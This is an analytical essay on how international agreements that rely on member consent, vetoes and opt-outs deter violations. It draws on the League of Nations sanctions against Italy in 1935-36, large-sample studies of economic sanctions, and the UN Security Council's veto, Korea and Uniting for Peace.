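# Deterrence and enforcement in international agreements that rely on member consent and opt-outs

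## How consent-based agreements deter, and where they can fail

An international agreement binds only the states that accept it. No higher authority can punish a breach, so the members must do it themselves, and many agreements give each member some say over whether it takes part in enforcement. Some require unanimity before members can act. Some let a member exempt itself from a rule it dislikes or stay out of a trade embargo that the others have begun. Military pacts usually leave each government in command of its own troops. Arms control, trade, alliance and environmental treaties have included such provisions for a century, and proposals for an agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) include them too.

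A government will more readily sign a strict rule if it knows it can later decline to enforce it, whether against a friend or against itself. But every other member has the same right, and a state thinking of breaking the rule can expect some of them to use it. Members therefore get a strict text but weaker enforcement. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much enforcement the rule needed, a question on which scholars of international law and politics have disagreed for decades.

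### Four ways to keep a right of refusal

Under consensus, a proposal passes only if no member objects, so every member holds a veto, whereas some organisations give a veto to only a few members. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a panel ruled on trade disputes, but either party, including the offender, could block both the panel's report and any retaliation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, count only one use of sanctions in GATT's history. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which succeeded GATT in 1995, began with reversed consensus, under which a measure takes effect unless all members agree to stop it. A state that lost a case could then block the ruling only if every other member, including its opponent, agreed.

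An opt-out is any legal way for a member to stay in an agreement while escaping part of it. It may be a reservation, which a state enters when it joins, or an objection procedure, which frees a member from a new rule if it objects within a set time. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) points to treaties whose members can make technical regulations by a special majority, often with a right for outvoted members to opt out. Members vote on civil aviation safety rules in this way, for example. A withdrawal clause lets a member leave the agreement altogether, usually after notice. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* discusses a random sample of 142 treaties, 60 percent of which had such a clause. Most of the clauses require six or twelve months' notice, and few require a reason.

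Members are legally bound to apply a mandatory sanction, but each may decline to apply a recommended sanction, which a body only urges on them. Contributing armed force is nearly always voluntary because only national governments can commit their armed forces, an arrangement called retained control of force. A treaty may oblige its members to help the victim of an attack but let each decide whether to send troops or a diplomatic note.

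How much consent requirements and opt-outs weaken deterrence depends partly on whether the offender is a member. In a system of collective security, all members undertake to act against any member that attacks another. The state they may need to punish therefore takes part in their discussions, may have a vote, and probably has friends among the other members. In a collective defence alliance, members undertake to help one another against attack, usually from outside. An outside attacker cannot veto the response, although it can still hope that one of the allies will hold back.

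Agreements can deter by punishment, which threatens a penalty after the act, or by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed. Treaties on oil pollution at sea have used both. From 1954, they limited how much oily ballast water a tanker could discharge on a voyage, but captains who broke the limit ran little risk because hardly anyone could observe them. In 1978 the UN's shipping body required new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which keep the water from mixing with the oil. A captain of such a ship has almost no oily ballast to dump, and Chayes and Chayes put compliance with the tank rule at close to 100 percent.

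### The condition for deterrence

Take a government that weighs a violation coolly. The threat of a penalty deters it when

gain < chance of detection × chance of a collective decision × share of members who act × full penalty

Here the full penalty is the violator's loss if every member takes part. The share weights members by the penalty they can impose, so a large trading partner counts for more than a small one. The rule for the size of the penalty follows Downs and colleagues, who argue that a violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains from the violation. Whether the punishment deters does not depend on whether it matches the harm to the victim or mirrors the offence.

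Because the terms multiply, a high value in one cannot make up for a zero in another. Perfect inspections deter nobody if the members can never agree to act on them. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, in which the violator would gain 100, the full penalty is 200 and the chance of detection is 0.8.

| Arrangement | Chance of a decision | Share who act | Expected cost to violator |
|---|---|---|---|
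| Automatic penalty | 1 | 1 | 160 |
| Consensus of 12 members, each agreeing with probability 0.95 | 0.54 | 1 | 86 |
| Recommended sanction, which members carrying 60% of the penalty join | 1 | 0.6 | 96 |
| Consensus of 12, followed by a recommended sanction | 0.54 | 0.6 | 52 |
| Violator holds a veto | 0 | n/a | 0 |

Only the automatic penalty exceeds the gain of 100. The figure of 0.54 is 0.95 to the twelfth power, so it is this low even though each member is very dependable. With nine members the expected cost would be 101, just enough to deter, but a tenth would lower it to 96.

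That comparison holds the penalty fixed, but a new member usually adds to it, for example by bringing its own market into an embargo. Under consensus, each newcomer of this kind cuts the chance of a decision by a twentieth, so it strengthens the threat only if it raises the full penalty by a little over 5 percent. A major economy would easily add that much, but many small states would not. A friend of the violator, which agrees only half the time, would have to double the penalty.

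The zero in the last row applies only to collective enforcement. Downs and colleagues report that between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT, without waiting for GATT's approval. A violator with a veto may therefore still face a strong and angry partner acting alone, but it faces no threat that depends on the agreement.

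The weakest assumption in the table is that the twelve members decide independently. Governments see the same evidence, follow the same leading power and sometimes buy their gas from the same supplier. This correlation can make consensus much more likely than simply multiplying the members' individual probabilities would suggest. If all twelve always decided alike, the chance of consensus would be 0.95 instead of 0.54, and the violator's expected cost would be 152.

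When members' willingness to agree rises and falls together, deterrence is stronger against a violator that cannot choose when to violate the agreement but weaker against one that can. Suppose that half the time the political climate favours action and each member agrees with probability 0.99, while in the other half, perhaps during a recession or a war elsewhere, the probability is 0.91. Each member still agrees 95 percent of the time on average, but the chance of consensus averages 0.60 and the expected cost 97, higher than the 86 in the table. A violator that can judge the climate faces an expected cost of 142 when it favours action and 52 when it does not, so it will wait for the lower figure.

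A single figure of 0.8 also oversimplifies detection. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that scholars have said little about how international institutions supply information on compliance, although arrangements vary enormously. The nuclear non-proliferation regime, for example, has an organisation that carries out routine and special inspections, but many other regimes have nothing similar.

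### Violations that a penalty does not reach

The condition describes a government that knows it would be breaking a rule and weighs whether it would gain from doing so, but some governments never weigh this because they believe they are acting lawfully. During the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 with the Soviet Union restricted. The administration set up a legal unit in the Defense Department, which checked every proposed test against detailed internal rules and concluded that the tests were lawful. The rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. A heavier penalty for breaching the treaty would probably have done little, except perhaps to make the unit more careful, because the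 officials did not think they were risking a penalty. A more precise treaty text or a tribunal with authority to interpret it might have helped.

The threat of a penalty is also less likely to deter a government that believes its conduct is safe. If the danger is an accident, the government doesn't intend to cause it, and a government that thinks an accident is unlikely will think the penalty is unlikely too. The threat can still make it take more care, but only to the extent that it thinks something might go wrong.

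Deterrence is also harder when a violation brings irreversible gains. The condition compares the gain with the penalty as though both arrived at once, but collective decisions take time. At a discount of 5 percent a period, the rate Downs and colleagues use in their model, even the automatic penalty in the table stops deterring if it arrives ten periods late, because the expected penalty falls from 160 to 96. Delay matters more when the violation itself changes the balance. A state that has seized territory or finished a weapon may be much harder to punish than before, so the full penalty shrinks by the time members apply it. If the threat fails, punishment may not restore what the victims have lost. For such conduct, an agreement has to rely more on denial, or on inspections early enough to leave time for a response.

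### Whether agreements need enforcement

Abram and Antonia Chayes, whose critics came to call their position the managerial school, would object to starting from penalties because they hold that deliberate treaty breaches are infrequent. They argue that states help write the treaties they sign, so the terms tend to suit them. Officials follow established rules rather than weighing the advantages of compliance each time, and an official who proposed an open violation would struggle to persuade colleagues. Governments also feel some obligation to keep their word.

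On this account, states often fall short because the text is ambiguous, they lack capacity, or social and economic change takes time. The Soviet Union could presumably have destroyed the missiles that the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) obliged it to destroy, but it broke up, and some of the successor states may have lacked the money and technical knowledge to do so. Punishing them would have been pointless. Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer dispute procedures, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing, backed by steady demands for explanations. They regard sanctions as costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect.

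The main example offered for persuasion is a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the national territory and face outward, but this one was seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government claimed for years that it tracked objects in space. American officials kept pressing, the explanation became less credible, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout. This is a good case for persuasion, but persuasion was not the only pressure. The United States had also tied progress on further arms agreements to the outcome, which would have mattered to a government that wanted those agreements.

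Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally high but deny that this proves much. States choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect members to break. Downs and colleagues give the analogy of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in schools that have cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the under-rehearsed orchestras chose easier music. The difficulty of the music corresponds to a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes members depart from what they would have done without it. Members gain little by cheating on a shallow agreement, so it needs little enforcement.

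They quantify the link with a model of two states that each start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of at most about 37 percent. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the general point also applies to the condition above, because a rule that requires a bigger sacrifice increases the gain from breaking it.

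Their evidence from arms control suggests that states comply more readily with agreements that require little change. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers, and its successor, SALT II, allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Both were easy to keep. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its signatories cheated. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and Japan broke the rules often and in secret, which is hard to attribute to unclear drafting.

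The late Cold War treaties fit the argument less well. The agreements on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms all required large cuts and had almost no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues concede that these treaties look deep, but suggest they may be shallower than they look because the Soviet system whose behaviour would serve as the baseline had ceased to exist. This explanation has some merit, but the missile treaty dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The explanation also comes close to reclassifying any deep treaty that succeeds without enforcement as a shallow one.

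Both sides also cite the oil tanker rules as evidence. Chayes and Chayes stress that the ballast-tank rule made compliance easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues consider it decisive that a tanker without the right certificate could be barred from port or detained, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since the tanks denied captains the opportunity to pollute and the threat of detention gave owners a reason to install them. Port authorities could also detain a ship without a vote by the treaty's members, so the threat did not depend on how likely members were to agree to act.

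Broader evidence partly supports each side. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies and found that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to make treaties in other fields more effective. However, when treaties did have an effect, it came more through socialisation and shared norms than through long legal processes, which is closer to what the managerial school would expect.

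The disagreement over dangerous conduct is narrower than it appears, because even Chayes and Chayes expect members to insist on stricter compliance in security treaties, where each state has more to lose if others cheat. Help makes sense when a state lacks the means to comply, but the record of shallow treaties does not show that help and persuasion would be enough when a state has the means to comply and a strong reason to cheat.

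### What opt-outs buy

Helfer treats the right to opt out as insurance rather than a weakness. A government cannot foresee how a treaty will work out, how courts will interpret it, or who will be in power at home in ten years. A reservation or withdrawal clause limits its losses, so more states join, and those that join can accept stricter terms than they would accept permanently.

The gain from opt-outs is easiest to see under consensus. Suppose there are twelve equal polluters, eleven willing to halve their emissions and one willing to cut by only 10 percent. If the rule must bind everyone and needs unanimous agreement, all twelve cut by 10 percent. If the reluctant state can opt out, the other eleven cut by half and total emissions fall by 46 percent. Without an opt-out, negotiators may end up with something like the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution programme. Its members reached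 consensus, according to Downs and colleagues, by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution in the sea kept rising.

When one of twelve members opts out, an agreement can keep most of its value if the other eleven stay in and the one that left does not expand its own activity to replace what they have given up. Helfer warns that easy exits invite opportunism, and that the prospect of it discourages other members from investing in compliance. Opt-outs also work poorly where one state can cause the whole harm, as with the release of a dangerous pathogen. Exempting the one state that wants to take that risk leaves very little of the rule's value, even if every other state complies.

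States with a legal right to opt out may also face pressure not to use it. In 1989 the members of the convention on trade in endangered species voted to ban commercial trade in ivory, and any member could opt out by entering a reservation. Japan, a major importer, announced on the last day of the conference that it would not. The United States had hinted at trade sanctions, and Japan's offer to host the next meeting was at risk, as Chayes and Chayes recount. Hong Kong did enter a reservation but let it lapse after six months. Five African states kept theirs but promised not to trade before the next conference at the earliest. The right to opt out remained, but for a time pressure from the United States and a group of European countries took away most of its practical value. Few treaties reliably get that much attention from so many rich states.

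Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues' *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* tests whether deeper commitments discourage states from joining, by comparing ratifications of 211 global environmental treaties up to 2006 with the treaties' contents. Treaties with specific quantitative targets had about 30 percent fewer ratifications. Monitoring and enforcement clauses made no significant difference, while treaties with a dispute settlement procedure had 29 percent more ratifications and those with aid for developing countries had several times as many. Bernauer and colleagues consider this moderately good news, since it suggests that negotiators need not remove enforcement to attract members.

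That may be too hopeful. As Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge, the enforcement clauses in these treaties may be nominal, and a government has no reason to fear a clause that it expects nobody to use. Their data also leave out negotiations that collapsed, perhaps over enforcement. The finding about targets is more robust, and it fits the idea that states avoid deep commitments when they can see how deep they are. Governments also may not weigh these choices as rationally as the insurance theory assumes. Galbraith (2013) argues in *Treaty Options* that the way a treaty frames its opt-outs strongly affects how states use them, contrary to rational-choice accounts.

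Members may even want weak enforcement. Downs and colleagues suggest that trade negotiators set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let a leader give in to a powerful industry when pressure becomes too great. As an alternative, they consider admitting only states that will rarely need to cheat, so that this smaller group can hold itself to stricter rules with real penalties. They say nobody yet knows whether governments must choose between broad membership and a deep agreement. A small group's rules also do not bind non-parties (states that have not joined), though members may be able to penalize them for staying out, for instance by refusing to trade with them.

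## The League of Nations and Italy, 1935–36: sanctions each member chose

The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War set up in 1919, was the first attempt at collective security across most of the world. It relied mainly on economic sanctions, because British and French officials believed that the Allied blockade had defeated Germany and hoped the threat of another would prevent future wars. According to Benjamin Coates in Schaefer, Coates and colleagues' *Book Forum* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder thinks these officials overrated the blockade's part in the victory, but estimates that it contributed to 300,000 to 400,000 deaths in Germany. The League imposed sanctions on a major power only once, after Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member, in October 1935. Nearly all the other members took part, but Italy still captured the Ethiopian capital seven months after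 the invasion began.

### What members had promised

Article 10 of the *Covenant of the League of Nations* (1919) required members to preserve one another's territory and independence against aggression, but the League's Council, a small body that included the great powers, could only advise them how. Article 11 let any member call the Council together over a war or a threat of war. Article 16 set penalties for a member that went to war in disregard of the Covenant's rules on disputes, but a breach of Article 10 alone did not trigger them. Those rules required members to submit a dispute to arbitrators, a court or the Council, and to wait three months after the outcome before going to war.

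Article 16 treated a war begun in breach of the League Covenant as an act of war against every other member. The other members agreed to immediately cut off all trade, finance and personal contact with the offender, and to stop people in non-member states from dealing with it. These sanctions were mandatory, but armed force was voluntary because the Council could only recommend what each government should contribute. Members also promised to help one another limit their losses from an embargo.

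Article 16 did not specify who would decide whether a breach had occurred. Most Council decisions needed the agreement of every member present, so an accused state with a seat there might have claimed a veto. In October 1921 the League's Assembly, in which all members sat, adopted resolutions (reprinted in the *Evening Post*'s *Economic Sanctions*, 1935) under which each member had a duty to decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. If the Council thought one had, it would send members its reasons, invite them to act, and recommend a starting date and a joint plan. Some states could delay if that helped the plan or reduced members' losses. Pressure could start mild and increase, but members were to cut civilian food supplies only if all other measures were clearly inadequate.

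The resolutions still described sanctions as a treaty obligation for any member that recognised a breach, but a government could avoid acting by declining to recognise one. The Assembly meant the resolutions as provisional guidance until members ratified amendments to Article 16. Under one amendment, the Council would have given an opinion on whether a breach had occurred, without counting the votes of the states at war. The amendments never received enough ratifications, according to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*.

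The threat worked twice in the 1920s. In 1921 Yugoslavia gave up an incursion into Albania after the League warned it of a blockade. A similar warning to Greece in 1925 ended a border war with Bulgaria, according to Mulder's article *The economic weapon* (2022). Both targets were small states whose coasts the British navy could easily have closed, so it is hard to separate their fear of lost trade from their fear of warships.

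### From the invasion to the embargo

Italy was a much harder target, and its preparations were no secret. During 1934 and 1935 it moved nearly 390,000 troops and 100,000 support staff to its colonies bordering Ethiopia, many of them on ships that passed through the Suez Canal. The invasion began on 3 October 1935. Four days later the members of the Council found that Italy had violated Article 12. Each government gave its own judgment, so they did not need a unanimous decision that Italy could veto. The right to judge individually could have let members escape their duties, but here it let them act quickly.

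A co-ordination committee then drew up measures for governments to adopt under their own laws, and a smaller Committee of Eighteen did much of the work. Four economic measures took effect on 18 November, according to Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*. Members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending to it, buying its goods, and selling it certain materials of which League members were the main suppliers. The arms ban had little effect because Italy made its own weapons. Members expected more from the ban on Italian goods, which would deprive Italy of the foreign currency it needed to pay for imports.

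Oil, coal, pig iron and steel stayed off the sanctions list because Italy could buy them from states outside the League. On 2 November the committee discussed adding them but put off a decision, and it dropped the idea in January. The committee did not impose the immediate and complete break that Article 16 required. The Suez Canal stayed open, so Italy could keep supplying its army by sea.

Mulder counts 52 countries that joined the sanctions. Ristuccia names eight League members that opposed them: Albania, Austria, Chile, Hungary, Paraguay, El Salvador, Switzerland and Venezuela. The two counts are hard to reconcile if joining meant applying every measure, so some of the 52 probably applied only some of the measures. Austria and Hungary, which bordered Italy or lay close to it, both increased their exports there, according to the newspaper article *Sanctions Policy*. The article argues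 against sanctions but uses official figures published in Geneva. It reports that Austria's exports to Italy rose from about $800,000 to $1 million, while Yugoslavia's almost stopped.

Italy's trade fell sharply. Importers rushed in supplies during November, but total foreign trade was down to 79 percent of normal in December and 55 percent by February, according to League figures in a second newspaper article headed *Economic Sanctions*. Wheat imports in January were only 30 percent of normal. The *Evening Post*'s *Effect of Sanctions* (1936) reports that British coal exports to Italy dropped from 420,373 tons in December 1934 to 19,098 a year later, even though coal was not under embargo. Italy presumably had less sterling to spend once Britain stopped buying its goods, and it could turn for coal to Germany, which had just left the League.

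The United States had never joined the League. American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold, according to *Collective failure*, a Brandon University summary of research on the crisis. Neutrality legislation prevented President Roosevelt from imposing an embargo, and a book review on the history site Bunk recounts that the Senate refused to give him that power. League members therefore had reason to fear that an embargo of their own would lose them oil sales without depriving Italy of oil.

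Three weeks after sanctions began, the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, privately agreed on a peace plan that would have given Italy much of Ethiopia and given Ethiopia a corridor to the sea in return. The plan leaked to the French press, and public anger in Britain forced Hoare to resign. His successor, Anthony Eden, proposed an oil embargo on 2 March 1936, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it. On 7 March Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of Germany that treaties required him to keep demilitarised. This made many in London and Paris even less willing to quarrel with Italy. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May. The League voted on 4 July to end the sanctions and lifted them on 15 July.

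### Why the sanctions failed

Weak legal design explains only part of the sanctions' failure. Members detected the breach at once, reached a finding within four days and mostly took part. They fell short on one term of the deterrence condition, the size of the penalty, and the penalty also came too late. The 1921 resolutions contributed by giving governments a respectable legal basis for starting with partial measures. Had members applied Article 16 as written, oil and coal would have been under embargo from the start. But the resolutions allowed gradual pressure without requiring it, and Britain and France could have pressed for more.

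Britain and France held back largely because of Germany. Both governments saw Italy as a partner against Nazi expansion into Austria and the Balkans, and they also wanted to keep the League intact as a threat to Hitler. Ristuccia argues that they could keep either Italy or the League, and lost both by trying to keep both. The two governments also feared that Italy would attack them if they pressed it too hard. Smith, in *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936*, shows from cabinet papers that Britain organised the sanctions, if reluctantly, and doubts that the League would have imposed any without it. Some historians therefore go too far when they accuse Britain of failing to rally the League at all.

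The decision to leave the Suez Canal open is the best evidence that fear of war mattered more than law or American oil. Closing the canal would have cut the main supply route of an army already in the field, and it would have needed no help from the United States. The British Admiralty believed that closure together with a naval blockade would force Italy to give in. Hoare and Laval ruled out closure because it might lead to war.

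The British Treasury favoured draining Italy's gold and foreign currency over blocking its imports, and one official wanted to make sure that Mussolini "pays through the nose". This would have taken about a year, and many observers expected the war to last longer than that. Mussolini bet that he could win first. He stockpiled materials, restricted imports and asked Italian women to give their jewellery to the state. According to Providence's *Relearning the Economic Lessons of Great Power Conflict* (2023), Mulder finds that British officials later concluded that Italy had avoided financial catastrophe by keeping access to key commodities and finishing the war before its reserves ran out.

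TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* relates that Mussolini warned Laval in late November that Italy would regard an oil embargo as "an unfriendly act". According to the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini told Hitler in 1938 that an embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week, but the supply figures do not support this claim. A League committee of experts estimated that Italy held 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes of oil and oil products in December 1935, while the war consumed 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. Even on the least favourable figures, the stocks would have lasted the army almost two years if it had first claim on them.

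Italian industry was more vulnerable. The experts thought an embargo applied by every country would take three to three and a half months to take full effect. One that began on 18 November would have done so by early March, two months before Addis Ababa fell, but one adopted on the day of Eden's proposal would have been too late. If League members acted alone, the experts expected the embargo only to make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to buy. They thought it would be effective if the United States held its exports to their normal pre-1935 level.

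The effect on Italy then depended on what level of American oil deliveries counted as normal. Ristuccia estimated Italy's demand for crude oil from monthly data for 1930 to 1935 and projected it into the months of sanctions. If American deliveries had stayed at their average of about 2,000 tonnes a month, Italian industrial output would have fallen by 80 percent in March 1936. If they had matched their highest month, about 11,400 tonnes, output would have fallen by only 28 percent between March and June, and hardly at all if the Italian government had also doubled the price of oil relative to wages. Ristuccia concluded that the League could not have succeeded alone. The estimate is fragile, however, because the same model predicts that Italy would have wanted no crude oil in June 1936.

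The published version of the study, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (Ristuccia 2000), added fuel oil and the heavy residual oil that refineries turned into lighter products. It concluded more hopefully that an embargo covering these could have worked if the United States had merely kept its exports at peacetime levels. But American exports were soaring, and the large oil companies had assured Italy's trade minister that they would keep supplying Italy. Even a successful embargo would have damaged Italian factories long before it stopped the army, so it could have forced a retreat only if Mussolini gave in to economic pressure while he was winning the war.

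A coal embargo would probably have mattered less. Ristuccia estimates that Italy needed 11.0 million tonnes from November to June and could have obtained 8.6 million without League members, over half of it from Germany. Italy could have closed most of the gap by heating buildings less and curbing industries such as construction.

Mulder rejects the common view that the League's sanctions were weak, and argues that they failed because their strength made them difficult to implement. Coates objects that this comes close to the familiar claim that sanctions would work if only governments tried them fully. Mulder also criticises the League for doing too little to help Ethiopia, and Coates's objection does not apply to that criticism. John Maynard Keynes argued that large-scale financial support would have transformed Ethiopia's defence. Ethiopia never received this aid, which would have been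 a form of deterrence by denial and need not have waited for Italy's reserves to run out.

The episode also encouraged other governments to prepare for sanctions. According to Thomas Coffey's CIA review of Mulder's book (2022), Germany studied how Italy had resisted the League's sanctions, and Japan sent a secret mission to do the same. Both were alarmed by how close the League had come to succeeding, and they looked for supplies that nobody could cut off, partly through conquest. Sanctions that hurt a target without stopping it can thus make later sanctions less effective.

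### Sanctions in large samples

One failure is weak evidence about sanctions in general. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott compiled the best-known dataset. The third edition of their *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007, with Barbara Oegg) covers 204 episodes since 1914. They score each episode from one to four on how far the state imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and from one to four on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiply the two scores. A product of nine or more counts as success, so an episode needs at least three on both scales. By this definition, 34 percent succeeded. Among the 19 attempts to disrupt a military adventure, the category closest to the Ethiopian case, only four did.

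Robert Pape thought even this too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he accepted only five of the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition. He attributed 18 of the others to military force. In eight he found that the target had never conceded, six were trade disputes that he did not count as sanctions, and three were impossible to judge. Elliott replied that he had used the wrong test, because governments usually combine sanctions with other pressure and hope only that the sanctions will help. The gap between 5 and 40 therefore depends largely on whether sanctions must work by themselves to count as successes. An agreement that relies on sanctions alone is likely to have a success rate nearer to Pape's figure.

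Both counts may understate deterrence, because when a threat works, no sanction is imposed. Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) found that economic coercion succeeds more often when it ends at the threat stage. Governments that fear the economic damage give in early, so the sanctions that states impose fall disproportionately on stubborn targets. The League's experience in 1921, 1925 and 1935 fits this pattern. A later dataset by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi covers 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions from 1945 to 2005. Many of these cases are ordinary trade disputes, though, and success in winning tariff concessions is weak evidence about whether threats can prevent an invasion.

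Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) studies 99 cases of states trying to get others to join their sanctions. It found more cooperation when an international institution had called for sanctions and when the leading state accepted high costs itself, which made its commitment more credible. Some of the support credited to institutions may have already existed, since governments are more likely to seek an endorsement they expect to win. Cooperation also does not guarantee success. The League secured a great deal of it against Italy, but for measures that its leading members had chosen partly to limit their own risks.

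Suppliers outside the group can undo even a legally binding measure. The UN imposed an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, when the country was importing $130 million worth of arms a year. Ten years later it was importing $220 million worth, according to an article from the Hoover Institution, because enough other sellers were willing to supply it.

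## The UN Security Council: force lent by its members

League members had judged for themselves whether Italy was an aggressor, and had largely chosen their own penalties. The founders of the United Nations (UN), which replaced the League after the Second World War, gave both decisions to a Security Council of eleven members, later fifteen, and obliged all UN members to carry them out. They also intended the Council to have armed forces on call, but no government ever supplied them. The Council therefore has to ask for troops each time, and any of its five permanent members can veto the request.

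### What the Charter corrected

Under Article 39 in *Chapter VII* of the UN Charter, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then make recommendations or take binding decisions. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and diplomatic relations. If the Council thinks these would be inadequate, Article 42 allows it to take military action by air, sea or land without trying sanctions first.

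Under Article 43, members undertook to make troops, facilities and rights of passage available when the Council called for them, but only under special agreements that each state would negotiate and ratify. A committee of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff tried to settle the general terms in 1946 and 1947. The Soviet Union wanted all five to contribute identical forces. The other four preferred contributions of comparable overall strength, which would have let the United States supply most of the ships and aircraft. They never resolved this, and the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* records that no state has ever concluded an agreement. Members must apply sanctions that the Council orders, but without these agreements each still decides whether to fight.

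Under Article 27, a decision on anything beyond procedure now needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes to recommend a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement, so a permanent member that commits aggression can veto enforcement against itself.

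In the earlier numerical example, each member agreed to act with probability 0.95. Fifteen such members would reach consensus about 46 percent of the time. Under the UN rule, only the five permanent members can block a decision alone, which raises the chance of agreement to 77 percent. If all members then applied the full penalty, the violator's expected loss would rise from 74 to 124, above its gain of 100. But if one permanent member were friendly to the violator and agreed only half the time, the expected loss would fall to 65. It would fall to zero if the violator itself held a permanent seat.

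The founders preferred this rule partly because they blamed unanimity for the League's gridlock, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the independent research group Security Council Report. But unanimity was not what saved Italy. Italy held a permanent seat on the League's Council, so a UN-style veto over sanctions would have let it block the embargo entirely. The Charter made punishment more dependable against most states, but it did so by letting the permanent members block any punishment of themselves.

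### Korea, 1950–53

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union had been boycotting the Council since January because the Nationalist government, which had fled to Taiwan, still held China's seat. Without a Soviet delegate to object, the Council found a breach of the peace that same day and told North Korea to withdraw. Two days later, *Security Council resolution 83 (1950)* recommended that members give South Korea whatever help it needed to repel the attack. Seven members voted in favour and Yugoslavia voted against, while Egypt and India did not vote.

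The Soviet government argued that the resolution was void because Article 27 required the agreement of every permanent member. The other members treated its absence as an abstention. In a letter that August, Stalin claimed he had kept his delegate away deliberately to let the United States entangle itself in a war, though this may have been an excuse for a blunder. The delegate returned on 1 August and soon began vetoing draft resolutions on Korea.

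The Council recommended help because it had no forces to order into battle. President Truman had committed American aircraft and ships before the vote. Of about sixty UN members, sixteen eventually sent combat forces, and several others sent medical units. Ethiopia, which the League had failed to protect fifteen years earlier, sent a battalion. In 1951 the United States provided about half the ground troops and more than 90 percent of the air power. South Korea, which was not a UN member, provided about 40 percent of the ground troops, so the other fifteen countries with combat forces there together provided roughly a tenth of the ground troops.

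On 7 July the UN Security Council recommended that contributors put their forces under a unified American command and asked Washington to name the commander. The UN secretary-general, Trygve Lie, proposed a committee of member states to coordinate the effort, but the United States declined. General Douglas MacArthur took his orders from Washington and later told senators that his connection with the UN was largely nominal. Truman dismissed him in April 1951 without needing a UN vote. The allies still had some influence because each could limit or withdraw its contingent. When Truman spoke loosely about using the atomic bomb, the British prime minister flew to Washington to argue against it.

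The intervention saved South Korea, but the prospect of it had not deterred the North. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had left South Korea outside the line that the United States promised to defend. He said that states beyond it would have to resist an attack themselves and then rely on the world's commitments under the UN Charter. An aggressor could reasonably have discounted those commitments, because they depended on American willingness to fight, which Washington had put in doubt, and on the Soviet Union not using its veto.

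### Uniting for Peace

Once the Soviet delegate was back, the United States looked for a way to act without the Council. On 3 November 1950 the General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. The resolution allows the Assembly to consider a matter at once if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including force after a breach of the peace. Any nine Council members can refer the matter to the Assembly, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The Assembly can also take it up on its own initiative. In either case, its recommendations need a two-thirds majority.

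The resolution removed the veto from the decision, but any resulting measures are voluntary because the Assembly cannot oblige members to act. According to Security Council Report, the Council has referred a problem to the Assembly eight times, and the Assembly has itself invoked the procedure five times. The Assembly has recommended force only once, in February 1951, when it asked states to support the operation already under way in Korea.

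Two crises in the autumn of 1956 showed how much the effect of an Assembly recommendation depends on which states back it. After Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt and vetoed action in the Council, the Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew, largely because the United States refused to support the pound while British troops stayed. The Assembly also demanded that Soviet troops leave Hungary, but no state was prepared to put comparable pressure on the Soviet Union, and its troops stayed.

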